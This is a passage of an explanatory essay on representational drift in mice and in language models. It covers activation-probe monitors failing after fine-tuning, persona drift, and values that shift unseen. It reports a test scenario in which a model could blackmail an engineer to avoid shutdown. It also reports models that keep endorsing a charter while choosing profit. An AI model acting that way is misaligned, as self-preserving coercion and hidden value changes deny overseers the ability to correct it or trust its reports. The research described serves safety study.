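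Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal coding carries more stable cortical visual representations than firing rate over time*, looked for timing of this kind in the visual cortex. They implanted very flexible electrodes in mice and followed the same neurons for 15 consecutive days. The mice saw nearly 12,000 images a day, according to Rice University's *‘Rhythm beats volume’*, including moving and still stripes, small patches and natural scenes. Patterns of spikes over tens of milliseconds were more stable than firing rates, especially in cells whose rates looked unreliable. Decoders that used timing could identify images days later without retraining. The order and delay with which pairs of neurons fired also stayed similar from day to day. Rice University calls this timing a rhythm, but the study compared fast patterns of spikes after an image appeared, not the spikes' position within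 a brain wave.

A second study, *Firing rates in visual cortex show representational drift*, reached a similar conclusion with videos. It compared firing rates with the relative order in which neurons spiked in six visual areas. The rates drifted between repetitions and between blocks of showings, while the spike sequences stayed stable. When many neurons were active, the sequences also carried more information than the rates.

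These results suggest that some reported drift comes from measuring only part of the code. Decoders that used spike timing lost less accuracy over days, but they may still have lost some. The results also do not show that mice use timing to recognize images. An experimenter could test this by using light to shift the spikes of selected neurons by a few milliseconds while keeping the number of spikes constant. If mice use timing, this shift should change their choices, and changing the number of spikes while preserving their order should matter less.

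### Steadier codes downstream, and codes for reward

Codes may also be stable further along a pathway. Van der Veldt and colleagues note that neurons in the lateral septum, which receives signals from the hippocampus, have comparatively stable codes. This fits poorly with their proposal that each stage of processing adds its own drift to the signals it receives, because here the later stage seems to change less.

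The septum can stay steady even if no group of cells in the hippocampus stays fixed. Septal neurons might average out independent drift, adjust their synapses or receive a stable signal from another region. Recording the two areas together for weeks would help distinguish these possibilities, especially if researchers also measured how strongly individual hippocampal cells affect the septum.

Another candidate for a stable signal is value, which in this research means expected reward, not a moral commitment. If a drop of sugar water follows a tone on half of the trials, the tone's value is half a drop.

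Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues (2023), in *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex*, report a code of this kind during reward learning. The code for odors in the piriform cortex, by contrast, drifts. An animal might therefore keep a stable pattern for what a smell predicts while the pattern for the smell itself changes. The connection between the two would then have to adjust as the smell's pattern changed, unless the animal relied on a steadier signal from the olfactory bulb.

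What an animal wants can also change completely while its code for value stays the same. Suppose one pattern of activity always stands for half a drop of sugar water, and another for a whole drop. If a tone that was followed by a drop half the time is now followed by one every time, it will come to evoke the second pattern instead of the first. The tone's value has doubled, though each pattern still stands for the same amount. Stable reward coding is therefore weak evidence that an animal's preferences will last.

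### A working core or a remnant

When turnover is gradual, some spines survive for a while by chance. If every spine had a 60% chance of lasting through any four days, about 13% would still be there after 16 days, and they would be no more important than the ones that disappeared. To identify a stable core, researchers first have to find more surviving spines than this kind of turnover would leave.

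Finding more stable cells than chance predicts doesn't show that the mouse depends on them. In the Stanford experiment, 2.8% of the cells were active in all ten sessions. If each cell had an independent 31% chance of being active in each session, fewer than one in 100,000 would have been active in all ten. Chance alone therefore can't explain the stable cells, but differences in excitability might, because a highly excitable cell could fire in every session whether or not the mouse depended on it.

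The most direct test is to silence the stable cells and, separately, an equally large group of drifting cells with similar firing rates and tuning. If the stable cells form a core, silencing them should do more damage. Disrupting the drifting cells while sparing the stable ones would test whether the stable ones are sufficient. For synapses, researchers would need to break up the clusters without using anesthesia or causing a general loss of connections. Tanaka's team hopes to manipulate the clusters, which would be a much better test than comparing two treatments that affect the whole brain.

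Experiments on linked memories show that such tests can isolate the role of a small group of cells. Zaki and Cai describe mice that had two aversive memories and came to associate them after recalling both at once. The neurons shared by the two memories were critical for the association, but not for either memory alone. A similar experiment on drift could use one label for the cells active at training and another for those active a month later. If silencing the cells active only at the later time impairs recall, the memory has come to depend on cells outside the original group.

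A fixed core might also support a behavior without directly producing it. In Rule and O'Leary's longest-lasting model, fixed connections guide the repair of a readout whose other connections change. Silencing these fixed connections for a few minutes could leave behavior almost intact, because the readout would still match that day's code, but errors should grow over several weeks of silencing as drift continues uncorrected. Researchers who tested only for an immediate effect could therefore mistake a necessary core for a remnant.

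## Drift inside trained language models

Synapses in a living brain keep changing even when the animal learns nothing new. The counterparts of synapses in a language model are its weights. After training a model, a company copies the weights to its servers and usually runs them unchanged until it releases a new version. If the model processes the same text in March and in April, its internal activity is the same apart from tiny rounding differences. Elapsed time and repeated experience, which both changed place codes in mice, have no such effect on a model with fixed weights.

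A model's internal response to a question can still change if developers alter the weights, usually through further training, or if the question comes after different text.

Fixed weights also make changes much easier to measure in a model than in an animal. Developers can keep the old version and give it the same text as the new one. They don't have to work out which neuron is which, and the input stays the same, whereas what a mouse sees changes when its gaze shifts. They can also compare behavior precisely, because a language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next.

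### Probes after an update

Some developers use probes as monitors, for example to flag harmful requests based on a model's internal activity. They usually train the probe once, while the model keeps receiving updates. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how often the old probe still works after these updates.

The experiment used two openly available models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which have roughly 2 billion and 7 billion weights. Duan trained probes to recognize harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, plus a refusal probe to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Each probe took a weighted sum of the activity at the end of the prompt, at one of six depths in the model. Duan then froze the probes and applied twelve kinds of update to the models.

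Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. The other seven were forms of fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method leaves the original weight matrix $W$ alone and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

In Duan's experiment, $B$ had 16 columns and $A$ had 16 rows, so if $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000, the training program adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Some updates kept the addition separate, while others merged it into $W$. QLoRA trains the addition on top of a quantized model.

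Duan scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Across 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, depth and training sample, the results were:

| Update | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all forms | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.75% |
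| LoRA, merged | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The share of large drops ranged from 0.8% to 3.3% across quantization families. Additions had nearly identical effects whether they were merged or kept separate, so the change in the weights caused the failures, not how the software applied it.

The probes for personal information failed most often, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the refusal probe. Part of this difference may be because two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the models to remove personal information from text.

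The models had usually kept the information. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes trained on the updated model's activity recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The old probes had gone out of date, as decoders do when the code in an animal's brain drifts.

Duan also repaired old probes by realignment, without any labeled examples. Let $h$ be the original model's activity for a prompt and $h'$ the updated model's activity for the same prompt. From many such pairs, Duan fitted a map $M$ that turns $h'$ back into something close to $h$, then applied the old probe's weights $w$ to the result:

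$$w^\top(Mh') = (M^\top w)^\top h'$$

The right-hand side shows that this is the same as giving the probe new weights, $M^\top w$. The prompts don't need to be labeled as harmful or harmless, because both versions are given the same prompts. For brain-computer interfaces, by contrast, Gallego and colleagues had to know the target of each reach to match recordings from different days.

In a targeted test of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. The standard for success was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUC or reach a final AUC above 0.70, but the typical repair did much better. For personal information, the realigned probes scored between 0.853 and 0.861 after the test's three updates, compared with 0.855 for the original model. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended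 on a real correspondence between the two versions of the model.

### More than a rotation

As with the monkeys' recordings, realignment can succeed even when the distances between activity patterns have changed. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two neurons and flags a prompt when that neuron's activity is above 1.5. In the original model, a harmful prompt produces (2, 1) and a harmless one (1, 2). An update swaps the two neurons' activities and doubles the second, so the patterns become (1, 4) and (2, 2). The old probe now flags the harmless prompt and misses the harmful one. Halving the second number and swapping the two back restores the original patterns. Rotations and reflections could not do this because they preserve distances, and the distance between the patterns has grown from about 1.4 to 2.2.

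In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much of the change in small language models is rotation. In all three training runs, probes matched to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Probes also failed when moved between models trained from different random starting points. An affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift activity, restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases. Dingeto fitted the map to about 7,000 pairs of activity patterns, without labels.

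Dingeto then tried more restricted maps. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. Maps that could also stretch the activity recovered nearly all of it once they could act on 16 to 64 dimensions. These figures come from only three pairs of models. One pair is a model and a later version of itself, and the other two are separately trained models, so "about half" is at best a rough estimate for continued training.

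Distances between patterns also change when developers turn a model that merely continues text into one that follows instructions. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, compared 23 pairs of models before and after such training. For each model, Raju calculated how far apart its activity patterns were for every pair of prompts, then compared the rankings of these distances:

$$\text{change} = 1 - \rho(D_{\text{before}}, D_{\text{after}})$$

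Here $D$ is the list of distances and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rankings. A pure rotation would give a change of 0, but the average was about 0.25. In a separate test on 16 models, quantizing to 8 bits gave a change of 0.0074 and quantizing to 4 bits gave 0.036, which fits Duan's finding that probes usually still work after quantization.

Training therefore seems to only partly preserve the geometry of a language model's activity. The geometry of brain activity was much steadier in the mice that ran the figure-8 maze, though positions in a maze are not closely comparable to unrelated prompts.

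### Whether the models' behavior stayed the same

None of these three experiments establishes that performance stayed the same, as the definition of drift requires. Duan measured how well probes classified prompts but did not check whether the models' answers changed, and some of the updates were meant to change them. Most of the labels also describe the prompt rather than the model's response. A request for help with a burglary is harmful whether or not the model complies, so a repaired probe shows that the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but not that it responds to them as before.

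One of Duan's results suggests that behavior can be a poor guide to which probes will fail. Training aimed at the models' refusals left the refusal probe comparatively stable, while training on personal information badly damaged the personal-information probe.

Dingeto reports no comparison of the models' outputs before and after the 1,500 steps, and a model that is still training may well be changing its predictions. Behavior must have changed in Raju's pairs, since changing it was the purpose of the training. Quantization comes closest to meeting the definition because its designers try to preserve the model's outputs, but it changes the internal activity very little.

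A proper test would be fairly easy. Researchers could run the old and new versions on a large set of prompts and select those where the next-token probabilities had hardly changed. If old probes failed on these prompts too, and realignment repaired them, the models would have drifted. The selection should include prompts unlike the fine-tuning data, because behavior might be stable only on familiar requests.

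### Training methods that allow drift

Experiments in continual learning have measured both behavior and internal activity in smaller networks. Researchers in this field try to teach a network new tasks without damaging its performance on old ones. Van der Veldt and colleagues sort continual learning methods by whether they allow drift.

Freezing the part of a network that performs an old task rules drift out. A softer method adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old task. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, uses

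$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k(\theta_k - \theta_k^*)^2$$

where $\theta_k$ is a weight, $\theta_k^*$ is its value after the old task, $F_k$ is its estimated importance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages harmless changes as well as harmful ones. In the one-neuron network whose two weights must multiply to 6, moving from (2, 3) to (3, 2) does not affect the output. But if both weights have an importance of 1, the penalty rises from 0 to $\lambda$.

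Replay would allow the same move. It mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training, so the network is penalized only if its answers to those examples get worse. Both pairs of weights give the right answer, so replay would not push the network back to the first pair.

Another method, orthogonal updating, restricts learning to changes that don't affect the old task's readout. It removes the part of each change that lies in the readout subspace and keeps the part in null directions.

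Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Keep Moving*, separately measured changes in activity in the readout subspace, which affect a task's output, and in null directions, which don't. They trained an image classifier on ten categories, then on ten further sets of ten. Each task had its own readout, which they froze once the network had learned the task. Strong weight penalties reduced both kinds of change. The penalties protected the first task but made the last one harder to learn. With replay, activity kept changing in both the readout subspace and null directions, yet the network stayed accurate on the first task and learned the last one well.

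Activity can move within the readout subspace without harming a frozen readout, because a classifier only has to give the right category the highest score. If a picture of a cat scores 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", a change to 7 and 2 alters the scores but not the answer. Anthes and colleagues also suggest that replay gives the network information about which parts of the subspace its old examples occupy, so that it can safely use the rest.

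To test cause and effect, they controlled how much learning could happen in each part. In a small linear network that recognized handwritten digits, confining learning to null directions preserved the old task about as well as freezing the hidden weights, without impairing learning of the new one. When they also restricted learning in the null directions, the new task became harder to learn and the old one was no better preserved. In a deeper nonlinear network, confining learning to null directions protected the old task almost completely but slightly impaired new learning.

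*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* compares the methods over longer sequences of tasks. One network learned 18 tasks that involved responding to, comparing or remembering simple stimuli. With replay, its accuracy on nearly every earlier task stayed at 95% or higher. Yet its activity drifted, and after it had learned the other 17 tasks, its activity during trials of the first had a correlation of only 0.59 with the original activity.

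The same paper reports that a strong weight penalty nearly froze the activity of an image classifier, which then learned later tasks poorly. The researchers also tried replay while penalizing any change in the network's activity on the first task. The stronger this penalty, the less the network drifted and the worse it learned new tasks, although it remained accurate on the first. The experiment doesn't prove that drift itself helps learning, because the penalty may have blocked other useful changes.

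The difference between methods that allow drift and methods that forbid it is partly a matter of degree. Van der Veldt and colleagues expect drift under functional regularization, which penalizes changes in a network's outputs instead of its weights. Anthes and colleagues tested one such method, Learning without Forgetting. It restricted the network's activity considerably when they set it to protect old tasks strongly, but it allowed moderate drift in the longer sequences of tasks.

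These results may not transfer directly to language models. An image classifier with ten categories and hundreds of hidden neurons has many null directions at its last layer. A language model's last layer typically turns a few thousand numbers into scores for tens of thousands of tokens or more, so it probably has few exact null directions, if any. Stable behavior would then depend more on directions that have little effect, or on later layers that change together with earlier ones, and replay allows for both.

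### When behavior changes before the internals

Fine-tuning can also do the opposite of drift, changing what a model writes while largely preserving the internal distinctions it had learned. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, first studied this with an artificial language whose grammar they knew completely. Four levels of rules generated each 16-token sequence. In the main experiment, every symbol could expand into any of six interchangeable pairs of symbols, somewhat as a speaker may choose between synonyms.

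After a model had learned this language, the researchers fine-tuned it on text that used only three of the six options for each symbol. At first, the model still chose the three omitted options half the time, but this share soon fell to nearly zero at every level of the grammar.

To test whether the model still represented the meaning of the deleted options, the researchers replaced a permitted option in a text with a deleted one that had the same meaning, then compared the model's internal activity for the two versions. The similarity stayed close to 1 long after the model had stopped producing the deleted options, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the model could also use deleted options in its input to predict what came next.

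This measure compares two texts in the same version of the model. If fine-tuning rotated the patterns for both texts together, the similarity would remain 1, but a probe trained beforehand could fail. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning preserved a relation between patterns. This is compatible with Duan's finding that fine-tuning often makes old probes fail while leaving the information available to new ones.

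#### Why the two changes take different times

Luo and colleagues attribute the early change to a consistent push from the training data and the late one to accumulated noise. Their training algorithm makes each update to a weight about as large as the learning rate $\eta$. If $t$ updates all push a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about $\eta t$. If their directions vary at random, they partly cancel, and the typical distance is only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. To move a distance $d$ therefore takes

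$$t_{\text{push}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

With a learning rate ten times smaller, a change driven by a consistent push should take ten times as many steps, and a change driven by noise should take a hundred times as many. The researchers trained models at three learning rates. The loss of deleted options from the output scaled as predicted for a consistent push, and the change in internal activity scaled as predicted for noise.

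They also changed the training so that it stopped lowering a token's probability once the token was unlikely enough. The internal activity still changed on the same schedule, so continued suppression did not cause the change. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their pre-fine-tuning values could preserve the old distinctions without affecting the initial change in output. Weight penalties also restricted drift in the experiments on image classifiers.

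A similar sequence appeared in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model had largely stopped writing French long before training step 100. Its internal activity still distinguished coherent French sentences from the same tokens in random order until about step 100, when that difference began to fade. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers reintroduced it before that point, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. Results were less clear in two larger code-writing models, where the researchers found a similar separation only in some cases.

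The late change resembles drift, and Luo and colleagues call it that. The model's own writing stays much the same while noise slowly alters its internal activity, as in the random walk along the solution manifold. But the model also gets worse at using the deleted options when it reads them, so by van der Veldt and colleagues' definition it is forgetting. A test of only the model's writing would miss this loss. In the early phase, the same test would wrongly suggest that the model had lost an ability it could still recover.

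### Changes within a conversation

The text that a language model is reading can change its internal activity without any change to the weights. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3, a 27-billion-weight model from Google. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, together with each possible answer. From its activity they fitted a "factuality" direction, along which true answers scored higher than false ones. For each set of questions, they then calculated

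$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the score along this direction, $q_i$ is a question, $a_i^+$ is its true answer and $a_i^-$ its false one. If the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores swap, it subtracts 5.

In the first test, a user declared "opposite day" in a short conversation and asked for false answers. After a few exchanges the margin became negative, meaning that false answers scored higher than true ones. The researchers had fitted an "ethics" direction in the same way, using questions about right and wrong, and it also reversed.

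These directions may have represented the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true or ethical one. The researchers therefore fitted a new factuality direction that worked both with and without the opposite-day instructions. They tested it on two conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which the model made mystical claims about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Scores for general science questions remained fairly stable, but the margin reversed again for questions about the topic of each conversation.

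The model's answers changed too, so this is not drift in the neuroscientific sense. The model answered 99.0% of the general questions correctly with no preceding conversation and 11.8% on opposite day. Its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness and from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, in each case after the conversation on that topic. After either conversation, it still answered 95% of the general science questions correctly, and its internal scores on those questions had changed little.

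The input was also different, because a model's input includes everything earlier in the conversation. A question asked on opposite day is therefore not the same input as that question asked by itself. A closer comparison from neuroscience would be a mouse that has just learned that the rules of its task have reversed.

The changes can reverse instead of accumulating. When Lampinen and colleagues gave the model a script in which two AI systems argued over whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Because the weights are fixed, a new conversation starts from the same state as before. The researchers interpret the reversals as role-play, not as a lasting change in what the model knows. In support of this interpretation, the model's activity changed in much the same way when it read a conversation that another model had written, but much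 less when it read a science-fiction story clearly labeled as one.

The reversals still matter for the idea that a direction of activity could keep a disposition stable. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing the model's activity along the same direction could have opposite effects on its answers at different points in a conversation. A direction that a probe identifies in one context may therefore have a different effect in another, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

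## Whether values need a fixed internal carrier

A value here means a lasting disposition to choose some outcomes over others, including in new situations. Someone who values honesty will tell a buyer about a car's faulty brakes and will also refuse to invent a figure for a report, although the two situations have little in common. The disposition can also persist for years without being used. A mouse's route through a maze is much simpler to preserve, because it applies to only one maze and the mouse usually runs it every few days.

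Stated opinions are imperfect evidence of a value, because people and models can praise honesty and still lie. Neuroscientists also use "value" in a different sense, to mean expected reward.

### A fixed component or direction

The best argument for a fixed carrier is that it would help a value extend to new situations. A model that values honesty has to apply it to sales letters, laboratory reports and computer code, and the circuits that handle these tasks may share very little. If they all use one internal signal, such as a direction of activity, the value extends to a new task as soon as the circuits for that task connect to the signal. But the signal then has to keep its meaning, or every circuit that reads it must adjust. A circuit can keep up with a changing signal only through regular practice, so a value that matters mainly in emergencies seems to need something that lasts without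 practice.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a candidate for such a direction in language models. Developers train these models to play a helpful character, the Assistant, but the models can still play others. The researchers had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, answer questions in 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. They averaged the internal activity for each role and calculated

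$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

where $\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average activity when a model answers as itself and $\bar h_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the roles. Pushing a model's activity away from the Assistant end of this axis made it more willing to take on another identity. Pushing towards the Assistant end made it less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told it to play a villain.

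The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. The researchers took two models that had only learned to continue text and pushed them along the axis. The models became more likely to describe themselves as people in helpful jobs, such as therapists and consultants. In the one model family where the researchers made the comparison, the main directions that separated the roles were nearly identical before and after the Assistant training. At least some directions can therefore keep roughly the same meaning through training that greatly changes a model's behavior.

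A model's position on the axis is much less stable than the axis itself. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved away from it when a user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their nature. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. It differs from representational drift because both the input and the behavior change. The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position. The researchers conclude that training only loosely ties models to the Assistant.

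To hold a model in place, they set a minimum $\tau$ for its position on the axis and corrected its activity $h$ whenever it fell below that minimum:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position on the axis, with $v$ scaled to a length of 1. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3 units of $v$. If the position is 7, nothing changes. Enforcing this minimum cut harmful answers to the villain prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. The behavior stayed steady because a process enforced a limit along a fixed direction.

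The axis measures closeness to a character who usually behaves harmlessly, rather than good values. The roles of angel and demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, yet a model gave harmful answers more often after playing the demon. Lampinen and colleagues found that one direction can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, which is another reason not to equate a direction with a value.

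### Preserved relations

Someone who has never seen a forged laboratory report can still recognize one as a kind of lie, because it resembles other lies more than it resembles honest mistakes. If values extend to new cases through such resemblances, the resemblances have to last, but the neurons that produce the underlying activity patterns could all change. Eppler and colleagues propose something similar for the brain, where the similarities between activity patterns would persist while the tuning of individual neurons drifts.

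This explains how a value could apply to new cases without a fixed direction, but distances between patterns do not determine which outcome is better. Suppose a model represents three outcomes by the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and chooses the highest. If drift changes those numbers to 3, 2 and 1, every distance between outcomes stays the same, but the model now chooses the outcome it used to rank lowest.

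A defender of this position can include actions among the relations that have to last. If the part of the model that chooses is reflected along with the outcomes, so that it picks the lowest number instead of the highest, the choices stay the same. This works, but the chain from outcome to action has to end in something that doesn't drift, which in a language model is the vocabulary. However much the internal patterns rotate, the last layer still has to raise the probability of "no" for the model to refuse. Preserved relations can carry a value if they connect the patterns to a fixed endpoint like this, and if something updates the connection as the patterns drift.

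### A process that keeps correcting errors

A third view holds that nothing in the learned part of a system has to last, as long as something keeps retraining it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has developed an account of the brain that shows how this could work. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that Byrnes divides the brain into two interacting parts, a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem.

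In Byrnes's account, the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex and the hippocampus. Its outputs are useless early in life and improve through experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Its circuits are largely determined by genes and respond to things like pain, food and faces. It sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes argues that the wish to behave ethically ultimately depends on innate social drives in the steering subsystem. Some sociopaths, for example, can answer questions about justice correctly without being moved by the answers.

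Suppose a child shares a toy, another child smiles, and an innate circuit that responds to smiles sends a reward signal. The cortex learns to expect the reward and to share again. If the cortical patterns behind this habit later drift far enough to weaken it, the child shares less, sees fewer smiles and has a reason to relearn the habit with whatever neurons are now available. On this account, the recorded drift doesn't threaten values, because nearly all of it comes from the learning subsystem, and the innate circuit that guides relearning is fixed and lies outside that subsystem. Fixed connections guided repairs in a similar way in Rule and O'Leary's longest-lasting readout.

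Innate circuits can preserve only what they can detect. Byrnes holds that they have no direct access to learned concepts such as debt, and the same must be true of forgery or consent. People with similar innate drives also disagree deeply about whether it is wrong to eat animals. The drives may keep a person responsive to others throughout life without preserving any particular value. A specific value would need further support from the learned part of the brain or from outside the brain, such as from laws, books and friends who object.

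Language models have no innate drives. When developers train a model further, the only correction comes from the signals they use in that round. Byrnes does not expect future AI systems to have human social drives unless someone works out how those drives function and developers choose to build them in.

### What would expose an error in a value

The evidence that brains stay reliable despite drift concerns places, smells and movements, where animals often get feedback on their errors within seconds. A mouse that turns the wrong way finds no water, and a monkey that reaches in the wrong direction sees its hand miss the target. The water is missing regardless of what the mouse's neurons encode, so the error signal doesn't depend on the code that drifted.

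Errors in values are harder to notice because people judge outcomes by their values. Someone whose concern for strangers has slowly faded can walk past a stranger in trouble without feeling that anything is wrong, because that feeling would have come from the faded concern. The new conduct might still conflict with an old promise, or a friend who sees it might object, but such signals come late, if at all.

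The conditions for following a drifting code are also harder to meet for values. A readout needs frequent practice and small changes between repairs, but a value that matters in rare emergencies may change a great deal between uses. Checking whether a person's values agree with each other would not reveal a shift that they all share, just as the simulated readout of a circular track could rotate as a whole and remain consistent. Drift research shows that correction can preserve a skill when the world provides feedback about errors, but it gives much less reason to expect that correction would preserve a value.

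The correcting signal may itself be wrong. Let $v$ be the weight that a model gives to other people's interests, and let $s$ be the weight that the training signal favors. If each round of training closes a fraction $k$ of the gap, then

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + k(s - v)$$

Suppose the developers want a weight of 1, but their signal pushes it toward 0.6. With $k = 0.5$, a weight that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65. A larger $k$ gets it to 0.6 sooner. The process then corrects drift away from 0.6 as well as it would have corrected drift away from 1.

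*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of a poor signal. A team at the AI company Anthropic wanted its model Claude to behave better in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team tried to select good training examples with the preference model, a separate network that scores Claude's answers during training. This worked even worse than simply keeping the examples in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The researchers believe the preference model, like Claude at the time, was a poor judge of good conduct in these situations.

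### The input that nobody tested

Suppose a model gives each possible action the score

$$y = a x_1 + b x_2$$

where $x_1$ is the benefit to the user and $x_2$ is the effect on everyone else, which is negative if the action harms them. The model takes the action if $y$ is above 0. At first, $a$ and $b$ are both 1. If every test involves only the user, $x_2$ is always 0 and the score is $ax_1$, whatever $b$ is. The weight $b$ can therefore move from 1 to −1 without changing the result of any test.

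Then an action comes up that benefits the user by 2 and harms others by 3. The original model scores it 2 − 3 = −1 and declines. The changed model scores it 2 + 3 = 5 and goes ahead, and greater harm would have raised the score further.

More training on the same kind of case would not repair this. If the correct score is $t$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, gradient descent changes $b$ by

$$\Delta b = -\eta\,(y - t)\,x_2$$

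which is 0 whenever $x_2$ is 0. Nothing pulls $b$ back, so noise or training for some unrelated purpose can move it freely. Replay has the same limitation, because it can protect only what the stored examples exercise.

The equations that Braun and colleagues derived for two-layer linear networks include this freedom explicitly. In the most general solutions, the weights that carry unobserved inputs into the network can take any value. The solutions that best tolerate noisy weights also leave these input weights free, because only errors on the training inputs count. Least-squares solutions, which make the network's overall input-output map as small as possible, cancel the effect of unobserved inputs, which would fix $b$ at 0. The model would then be more predictable, but it would ignore other people and, with a score of 2, still take the harmful action.

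This change is in a sense the reverse of drift, because the value changes while the activity and behavior stay the same on every tested input.

Developers can add tests for considerations they have thought of, but some situations are hard to test at all. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system could succeed if it went rogue. A realistic test would give the model a real chance to do harm, and a safe imitation may differ in ways the model can detect.

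#### Two motives that fit the same examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this kind of ambiguity in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. Midtraining is additional training on documents before a model learns to act as an assistant. The researchers used it to teach some models about dispatchers who choose trading ships by a charter of rules, and others about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

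When the motives later conflicted, the models mostly followed the one from their documents. The version of a model with about 110 billion weights that was trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the assistant put profit above the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

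Ordinary questions did not reveal the change. The 90% and 13% versions showed about equal knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to claim that they preferred rules to profit. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good choices, a model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose profit. Whatever carried the knowledge of the charter had survived, but the choices no longer depended on it in the same way. A probe for that knowledge could therefore have wrongly suggested that the value still guided the model.

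*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. The same fine-tuning examples can therefore support more than one value, and a model's earlier training influences which one it adopts.

### When training sets values and when it shifts them

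Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed this process through training. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had another model judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They defined a model's value on a topic as its average probability of taking each stance. If its probability of supporting immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, its value has shifted by 0.15. Such a shift is a change in behavior, so it is not representational drift.

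The first stage of fine-tuning, in which models imitate example answers, often changed these stances early. When one small model was trained on real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on a different set of instructions. Both data sets exist mainly to teach models to follow instructions, and nobody had set out to teach these political stances.

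The next stage, preference training, rewards a model for answers that people or other models rate higher. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely changes the stances from the first stage. This is a little too strong for some of their results, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27, but most shifts were smaller. They found that the preferred and rejected answers in popular data sets usually differ in style and hardly at all in the values they express, which likely explains the small shifts. When they wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one training method, DPO, shifted the models' stances considerably.

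Another method, PPO, hardly moved them even then. For each answer, it tries to increase

$$r - \beta D$$

where $r$ is the answer's reward, $D$ measures how far the model has moved from a frozen copy of itself, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger $\beta$ kept the stances closer to where they had started. The frozen copy plays a role somewhat like that of the steering subsystem in Byrnes's account, as a fixed reference outside the part that learns. It preserves whatever values the copy had, good or bad, and compares the two versions only on the prompts in the training.

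The study measured what models wrote when asked for an opinion. The ship experiment shows that a model can keep endorsing a rule it no longer follows, so stable stances are only partial evidence of stable values.

#### Same answers, different futures

Two models can also give identical answers now and still respond differently to the same further training. In the one-neuron network, the output for an input of 1 is the product of the two weights, so the weights (2, 3) and (6, 1) both give 6. If both networks are then trained for one step on the same input with a target output of 7 and a learning rate of 0.1, each weight grows by a tenth of the other. The weights become (2.3, 3.2) and (6.1, 1.6), and the outputs become 7.36 and 9.76.

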